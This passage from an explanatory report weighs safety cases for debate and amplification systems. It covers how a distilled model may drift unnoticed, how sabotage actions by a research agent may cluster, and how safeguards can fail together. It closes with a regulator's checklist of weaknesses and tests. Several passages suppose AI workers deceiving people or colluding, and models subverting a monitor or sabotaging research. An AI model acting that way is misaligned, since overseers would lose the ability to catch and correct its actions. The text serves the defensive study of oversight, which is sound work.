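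Claim 3 creates a problem for a distilled model. In the sketch, every answer goes through debate and contributes to further training. But running the group of 1,111 workers takes too many resources for it to judge more than a small sample, so the model could drift further before anyone noticed.

Claim 4 depends on how she uses the system. Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million will have that many. But the average over 1,000 runs would also be 0.1% if every action in one run were bad and the other 999 runs were perfect, so she would need evidence about how errors cluster. Drug approval is a harder case, because one wrong review can harm thousands of patients. If the system only suggests dangers for human reviewers to investigate,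 and they still do their usual work, its omissions do much less harm, and she can make a much stronger case for relying on it.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, the family that includes debate and amplification, in production. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for justifying a system after its development, when established practice in older industries uses the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For a factored system, developers would write the safety case before choosing how to split the task, so that they could still change the design if nobody could support one of the premises.

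### Do the safeguards fail together?

A builder who can't make any one safeguard reliable enough may hope that several together will be. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. As with voting, even a partial overlap in failures removes most of the benefit.

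Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could make the techniques fail. Three techniques that developers can add cheaply to current models, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Iterated amplification did well, with only two weaknesses in their table: its high cost and the chance that a trained model generalises in dangerous ways. But they add in the text that models working on different subtasks might deceive people or collude with one another, a weakness they don't count in the table.

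The favourable result also depends on a version of amplification that few builders would now use. Dung and Mai assume that the model learns its abilities through amplification, without earlier training on large amounts of text. They therefore conclude that amplification avoids "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other ways. A builder who uses ordinary language models as workers brings this weakness back. If she trains by approval, she also relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce, which is another weakness they think amplification avoids. Amplification would then share most of the weaknesses of the techniques it is supposed to back up.

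Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. The regulator can get more direct evidence by running all her safeguards on the same planted faults and counting how many get past every one. If three safeguards each miss 10% of 1,000 faults and their failures are independent, about one fault should get past all three, so 50 would point to a common cause. Faults that a model creates on purpose may be even harder to catch. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in the cases where the monitored model misbehaves, because the model has subverted the monitor or is colluding with it.

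### A checklist for the regulator

| Weakness | Visible sign | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't split well | Workers report nothing wrong but the answer misses something that a reader of the whole report sees | Non-experts use the system on old cases and experts check the results | Whether it works on questions that no expert can answer |
| Random slips | The same question gets different answers on different runs | n clean trials, which bound the rate at about 3/n | Anything about inputs unlike those in the trials |
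| Errors that workers share | Workers agree on an answer that independent evidence contradicts | Compare their errors on questions with known answers | Shared errors where nobody knows the answer |
| Misleading inputs | A small change in wording reverses the conclusion | Pay attackers to deceive the system and record their hours | How long a better attacker would need |
| Sound steps with a harmful result | Subquestions look for excuses, or the report leaves out what the regulator would object to | Plant faults in the way steps combine and see whether overseers find them | Kinds of fault that no tester thought of |
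| A trained model that departs from the group | Its answers differ from the group's, especially on unusual cases | Have the group judge a random sample of its answers in use | Failures too rare for the sample, or that the group can't recognise |
| Overseers who fall behind | They catch fewer planted faults with each new model | Repeat the test with systems of increasing ability | Whether the trend continues beyond the strongest system tested |
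| Safeguards that fail together | Several safeguards miss the same fault | Run all of them on the same faults and count joint misses | Whether a system could learn to defeat them all at once |
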